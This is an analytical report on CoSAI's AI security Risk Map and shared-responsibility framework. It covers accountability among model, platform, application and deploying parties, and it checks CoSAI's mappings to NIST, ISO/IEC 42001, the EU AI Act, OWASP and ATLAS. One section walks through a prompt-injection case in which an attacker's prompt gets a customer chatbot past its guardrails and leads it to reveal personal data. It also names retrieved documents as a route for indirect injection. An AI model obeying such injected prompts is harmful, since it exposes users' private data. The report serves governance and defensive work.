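CoSAI gives organizations a three-phase plan. In the first 30 days, an organization lists every AI system and supplier, assigns each system to the layers and looks for duties without a clear owner. It reviews past incidents and contracts, rates the gaps high, medium or low, and starts negotiating with suppliers. Over the next 90 days, it sets up a committee with a lead for each layer, writes the division of duties into its contracts, puts controls and monitoring in place, and rehearses an incident. The last phase lasts 12 months and consists mostly of regular reviews.

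The inventory is the most useful step, since an organization can't assign an owner to a system it doesn't know about. CoSAI allots the first month of the second phase to updating supplier contracts. That schedule looks hard to meet, because a small company has little power to renegotiate terms with a large cloud or model company.

CoSAI lists minimum evidence to request from suppliers. A model provider should supply model cards, documents on training data, bias tests, attack-test results and a list of software components. A cloud provider should supply an independent auditor's report on its controls, a summary of penetration tests and a commitment on how it handles incidents. CoSAI refers readers to a separate workbook for the detailed requirements. These lists are closer to a checklist than the Explorer is, because a buyer can mark each document as received or missing, but they set no minimum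 standard for the results.

CoSAI suggests using a language model to write other checklists. The appendix contains prompts to use with the SRF attached, including one for a "due diligence checklist" on a third-party model. Another asks the language model to name an owner for each of five risk categories taken from Google's framework. This method is quick, but two companies using the same prompt could get different owners for the same risk. The Risk Map and the SRF would fit together better if CoSAI published one reviewed table linking each of the 35 controls to an accountable party.

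### A prompt injection, party by party

The SRF's main worked example is a chatbot connected to a customer database. An attacker's prompt gets past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data. CoSAI says such incidents often stall because the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

CoSAI names four accountable parties. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the base model is to such prompts and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for protections that limit how far an attack can spread, such as isolating customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, input checks and data access controls that should have prevented the chatbot from accessing the personal data. The organization that deployed the chatbot is responsible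 for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could read and having an incident procedure.

The incident can have four accountable parties under the rule of one per component, because several protections failed and each can be a component with its own owner. Data access has to be split into two components, the access rule and its enforcement. If the organization classified home addresses as off limits and the developer connected them anyway, the developer is accountable, but if the organization never classified them, the organization is.

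The SRF doesn't always make that split. In the example, the developer is accountable for data access controls, but an appendix table makes the organization accountable for identity and access management and gives the developer only a supporting role. A reader could reconcile the two by taking identity and access management to mean control over who may log in, but CoSAI doesn't make that distinction.

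A second table divides accountability for the text that reaches the model. On a rented platform, the customer is accountable for users' questions and the chatbot's standing instructions, and the agentic provider is accountable for the prompts that plan an agent's steps. Accountability for retrieved documents is marked "Shared". Those documents are a common route for indirect prompt injection, so the SRF has joint ownership in one of the places where a single owner would help most. The joint accountability at L4 and L5 also breaks the single-owner rule, and in CoSAI's own list of evidence, three of the five layers have two accountable parties.

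The rule is still worth using, but each organization has to split shared items until each item has one owner. It should also name one person to lead the response. CoSAI says incidents stall because detection, containment and repair lack owners, yet it doesn't specify in the example who detects or contains the attack. Instead, the appendix includes a prompt for asking a language model to work this out.

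### Companies dividing their own duties

The firms with the most to gain from a favourable division of responsibility helped to write the SRF. CoSAI lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors, and the reviewers include people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. The board that approved the SRF represents CoSAI's sponsors. The original proposal asked for customers and specialists in regulated industries to take part, but none of the employers named in the credits is a hospital, bank or public body. Some contributors, including the three principal authors, are listed without an employer, so customers may have been involved.

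CoSAI's process is open to anyone, and the SRF puts substantial duties on model companies. They must check the sources and licences of training data, sign their models, disclose vulnerabilities and take responsibility for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. The last duty makes it unlikely that the SRF was written only to protect these companies.

CoSAI sets no minimum level of resistance to prompt injection for models, so a provider could document a serious weakness and leave its customers to deal with it. The SRF also shifts accountability towards application developers and agentic providers as autonomy rises, without giving model providers a larger share, even though a highly autonomous agent depends heavily on its model's judgement. Google, Anthropic and other model providers also sell agents, and would take on the extra duties for those products. The split isn't obviously unfair,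 but a buyer should treat it as a starting point for negotiation, preferably after a customer group has reviewed it.

### Legal liability

Being accountable under the SRF doesn't make a company legally liable. CoSAI says the SRF sets no consequences for failure and leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy.

CoSAI gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. CoSAI says nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise, though it offers no evidence for that. An SRF table might have helped the airline find the team or supplier at fault, but it would not have changed what the airline owed the passenger.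 To recover the money from a supplier, Air Canada would have needed a contract that allowed it.

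## How the work maps onto NIST, ISO and EU rules

A company that uses the Risk Map often has to satisfy other frameworks too. A customer may ask whether it follows the NIST AI RMF, an auditor may assess it against ISO/IEC 42001, and the company may be subject to the EU AI Act. CoSAI links its entries to items in outside frameworks so that a team could do a task once and show the result to everyone who asks. So far, the links to lists of attacks are fairly good, the links to NIST's framework are often wrong, and the controls have no links to ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act.

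### A voluntary framework, a certifiable standard and a law

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI RMF in January 2023. It describes results that an organization should achieve under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture; Map covers a system's context and possible harms; Measure covers testing and tracking; and Manage covers what to do about the risks found. Each function has numbered subcategories, such as Govern 1.6, which covers having a way to inventory AI systems. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist."

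NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The agency notes on the framework's web page that the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those subjects are outside CoSAI's scope, but a revision could renumber the subcategories that CoSAI cites.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, audits and reviews through which an organization controls its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organization meets these requirements. The standard's Annex A has 38 controls in nine domains, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Because the certificate covers the management system, it doesn't prove that a particular chatbot can resist an attack.

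The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes its four tiers: prohibited uses, tightly regulated high-risk uses, limited-risk uses with transparency duties, and minimal-risk uses that the Act mostly leaves alone. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Volume X · EU AI Act · Edition 2026.1*, a May 2026 guide on a personal website, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The change still awaited official publication at that time, so a company should confirm the dates in the EU's Official Journal. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most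 capable models to protect those models against cyberattacks.

The SRF describes NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act as complements to CoSAI's own work. It says that NIST defines what an organization should achieve, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how to manage it, the EU AI Act sets the legal duties for each level of risk, and the SRF names who is accountable. But NIST also asks organizations to document who is responsible for what, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign roles. An SRF table could help a company do both. The EU AI Act assigns duties itself, and a company can't use an SRF table to hand a legal duty to its supplier.

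### Checking the NIST codes

CoSAI links only controls to the AI RMF, because NIST's framework has no catalogue of threats to match with the map's risks. In its design document of November 2025, CoSAI set out four main links:

| Control | Code | CoSAI's reason | What the code covers in NIST's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Sanitization | MS-2.7, MS-2.8 | Data quality and provenance | 2.7: evaluating security and resilience; 2.8: examining transparency and accountability risks |
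| Model and Data Integrity Management | MS-2.3 | Verifying the integrity of data and models | Measuring performance in conditions similar to real use |
| Adversarial Training and Testing | MS-2.6 | Adversarial testing and robustness | Evaluating safety, including whether the system can fail safely |
| Application Access Management | GV-6.1, MS-2.11 | Access controls and authentication | GV-6.1: policies on third-party risks; MS-2.11: evaluating fairness and bias |

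CoSAI's key to the codes mistakenly gave MS as "Manage" and M as "Measure". NIST's Manage 2 category stops at 2.4, so codes such as MS-2.7 and MS-2.11 can only belong to Measure.

The link between access control and MS-2.11 is wrong, since deciding who may log in has nothing to do with testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly. The other links are weak rather than wrong. For instance, adversarial testing is relevant to safety, but MS-2.7, which covers security and resilience, would have been a more obvious choice. Measure codes are also a poor fit for most of these controls. Removing poisoned data makes a model more secure, but an organization meets MS-2.7 only by evaluating the system's security and documenting the findings.

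CoSAI has since corrected the key. The June 2026 version of its *Framework Mappings Style Guide* defines MS as Measure and MG as Manage, and tells contributors to spell out the function, as in "MEASURE-2.7". The controls table from the same month still uses the abbreviations, which CoSAI's automatic checks accept until the maintainers convert the old entries.

The links to NIST also changed in the June table, where CoSAI attaches 15 NIST codes to eight of the 35 controls. Three of the four controls from November no longer have any, and the fourth keeps MS-2.3. The fairness code has moved to the control on agents' permissions, where it fits no better than before. CoSAI also attaches MP-3.4, which covers the proficiency of the people who operate and work with an AI system, to four other controls, on agent identity, agent inventory, component identity and encrypted connections. At least five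 of the 15 codes therefore don't match the subject of their control.

A few of the newer links are good. The control on keeping an inventory of agents matches NIST's Govern 1.6 almost exactly. The control that stops runaway agents cites Measure 2.6, which includes failing safely. It also cites Manage 2.1, on the resources needed to manage risks, but Manage 2.4, on ways to switch off a system that misbehaves, would fit much better.

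The Risk Map gives no NIST code for any of its four governance controls, although they are the easiest to match because NIST's framework has a whole function for governance. One calls for security policies and education for employees, which is close to Govern 2.2, on training staff in AI risk management. CoSAI tells contributors that governance controls often lack equivalents in other frameworks. That is true of ATLAS, but NIST's framework has the most equivalents for these controls.

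### ISO roles without the ISO management system

CoSAI's *Frameworks*, the list of outside frameworks that contributors may cite, had six entries in June 2026. The only ISO entry was ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard that defines AI concepts and roles; ISO/IEC 42001 was not listed. CoSAI uses ISO/IEC 22989 to match the Risk Map's personas to ISO roles. For example, a firm that sells training data is an "AI Partner (data supplier)".

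An organization seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification has to declare its role. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the roles come from ISO/IEC 22989 and lists producer, provider and customer as the ones an organization can certify under. CoSAI's persona links could therefore help a company with this early step towards certification, but they don't help it find which of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001's Annex A its security work supports.

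CoSAI's documents are inconsistent about which ISO role fits the governance persona. The style guide assigns it none because it has no direct equivalent. The SRF matches it to "AI Customer" and, where it enforces regulatory duties, to "Relevant Authority". The style guide is more convincing, because a compliance team inside a model company isn't a customer, and a relevant authority in the ISO sense is a body such as a regulator.

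The SRF makes only one specific claim about ISO/IEC 42001, which is that the SRF's accountability structure can satisfy Clause 5.3. That clause covers assigning roles within an organization, but much of the SRF divides duties between companies. A control in Annex A of the standard covers allocating responsibilities among an organization, its partners, suppliers and customers. A company preparing for an audit would probably find its SRF tables more useful for that control than for Clause 5.3.

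### What a link to Article 15 would need

CoSAI lists the EU AI Act for both personas and controls, and its checks already enforce a format for citing the Act's articles. But none of the 35 controls in the June table cites an article of the Act. The SRF's persona descriptions give ISO roles but no roles under the Act.

One of the style guide's sample citations is also wrong. It says Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers the obligations of general-purpose model providers, but that article covers how providers of high-risk systems monitor those systems once they are on the market. The main duties for general-purpose models are in Articles 53 and 55. The format check would not catch this error if a contributor copied it.

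Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The Risk Map has entries for all of these.

Suppose CoSAI linked Training Data Sanitization to Article 15(5). Before relying on the link, a company would need to know:

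- whether its system is high-risk, since the article applies only to those systems
- whether it is the system's provider, the party that must meet the requirement
- which part of the duty the control covers, because Article 15(5) also calls for responding to attacks and resolving them, while sanitization mostly prevents and detects poisoning
- what evidence to keep, such as a record of what the filter removed and the results of tests with deliberately poisoned samples

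CoSAI's format can hold only the article and paragraph numbers. Under its rules, explanations go in the notes that accompany a proposed change rather than in the links, so someone who downloads the files won't see them.

The word "provider" could also cause confusion. CoSAI's model provider trains models, while the Act's provider of a high-risk system is the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. That will often be the firm CoSAI calls the application developer. For example, a software company that builds a recruitment tool on a rented model must normally satisfy Article 15. Its customer can become the provider by putting its own brand on the tool or substantially modifying it, so a fixed table of personas can't be used to determine who has the duty.

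### Why lists of attacks match more easily

CoSAI's risks were much easier to match to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. In November 2025, CoSAI matched 13 of its 15 risks to an OWASP category. The exceptions were the two kinds of model theft, Model Exfiltration and Model Reverse Engineering. Prompt injection has almost the same name in the Risk Map, the OWASP list and ATLAS. Controls can match just as closely. ATLAS has some countermeasures, although Workstream 2 complained that it lacked them, and CoSAI links its Training Data Sanitization control to one called "Sanitize Training Data". In June 2026, ten controls had ATLAS links and seven had OWASP links.

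Attacks are easy to match across frameworks because each has a method and a target, and two security experts can usually agree on whether they are looking at the same one. The NIST and EU frameworks are harder to match because they describe results an organization should reach, often by whatever means it chooses, so one control may partly serve several duties without fulfilling any of them. They also cover fairness, transparency and other subjects that CoSAI mostly leaves out. The same difficulty appears within the Risk Map, where CoSAI found no direct ATLAS match for four of its policy-related risks, including Excessive Data Handling.

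Some of the OWASP matches fit poorly. CoSAI put Model Evasion under prompt injection, though a sticker can make a car misread a stop sign without any prompt. It put Unauthorized Training Data under data poisoning, though a model trained on data without permission can still be sound. The newer control for protecting vector stores has no OWASP code, even though OWASP has a category called "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses".

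On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents, and ways to reduce the damage. Once final, it may suit the Risk Map better than the AI RMF does, because it sorts attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is close to how CoSAI labels its risks. The comment period runs until 18 December, so CoSAI still has time to suggest shared names.

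### From a link to compliance

CoSAI calls its links to outside frameworks a best-effort interpretation, with some only approximate, and says no outside framework's maintainers have reviewed or approved them. Under the style guide, contributors should be able to defend each link in one sentence and should leave the field empty if nothing fits well. The first batch did not fully meet this standard. The link between agent permissions and fairness testing, for example, seems hard to defend.

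An empty field may mean that nothing fits or that nobody has settled the question, and 21 of the 35 controls have no outside links. The Secure Controls Framework, another catalogue of security controls, avoids this ambiguity. Its *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, which covers the EU AI Act, labels an article "No Relationship" when no control matches it. The equivalent document for the AI RMF, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), marks links as "subset of" or "intersects with" and gives each a number for its strength, so a reader can tell a close match from a loose one.

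A company might try to map CoSAI's controls to ISO/IEC 42001 through NIST's AI RMF. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of published comparisons with the AI RMF, includes one by Microsoft covering ISO/IEC 42001 but none from CoSAI. The codes for CoSAI's control on agent permissions lead to fairness in NIST's framework, so a company that followed them would then look for fairness in the ISO standard. NIST lists only comparisons that reflect the AI RMF accurately, so CoSAI would have to fix its codes before applying. NIST says a listing is not an endorsement.

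Even a correct link shows only that two documents deal with the same subject. It doesn't show that a company has put the control in place, that the control works or that it covers the whole duty. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover. Neither CoSAI's links nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides that presumption.

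Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, take more account of this problem. All three work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their framework links 42 shared controls to about 50 risk scenarios and to legal requirements restated in simpler language. The links to risks can be loose because they only suggest what to do. For each legal requirement, they look for the smallest set of controls that would satisfy it and specify the tasks involved. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, links to a general control on fairness testing and adds the task of calculating whether a tool has a disparate impact on different groups.

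Eisenberg and colleagues also map the EU AI Act's requirement for technical documentation to a control on documenting AI systems, which comes with guidance on carrying it out. The same work can then support compliance with the Colorado AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. They leave it to outside bodies to determine whether the company has complied.

The framework was tested by mapping it to the Colorado AI Act. This is a useful check that the controls cover a real statute on paper, but it doesn't show that a regulator would accept the result. The framework also covers little about security. Only five of its scenarios address the subject, and its general control on access is far less detailed than CoSAI's controls for agents. CoSAI could keep its own controls and adopt the framework's method of linking controls to law, recording the tasks and evidence that each article requires. The SRF's lists of evidence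 already contain some of what CoSAI would need.
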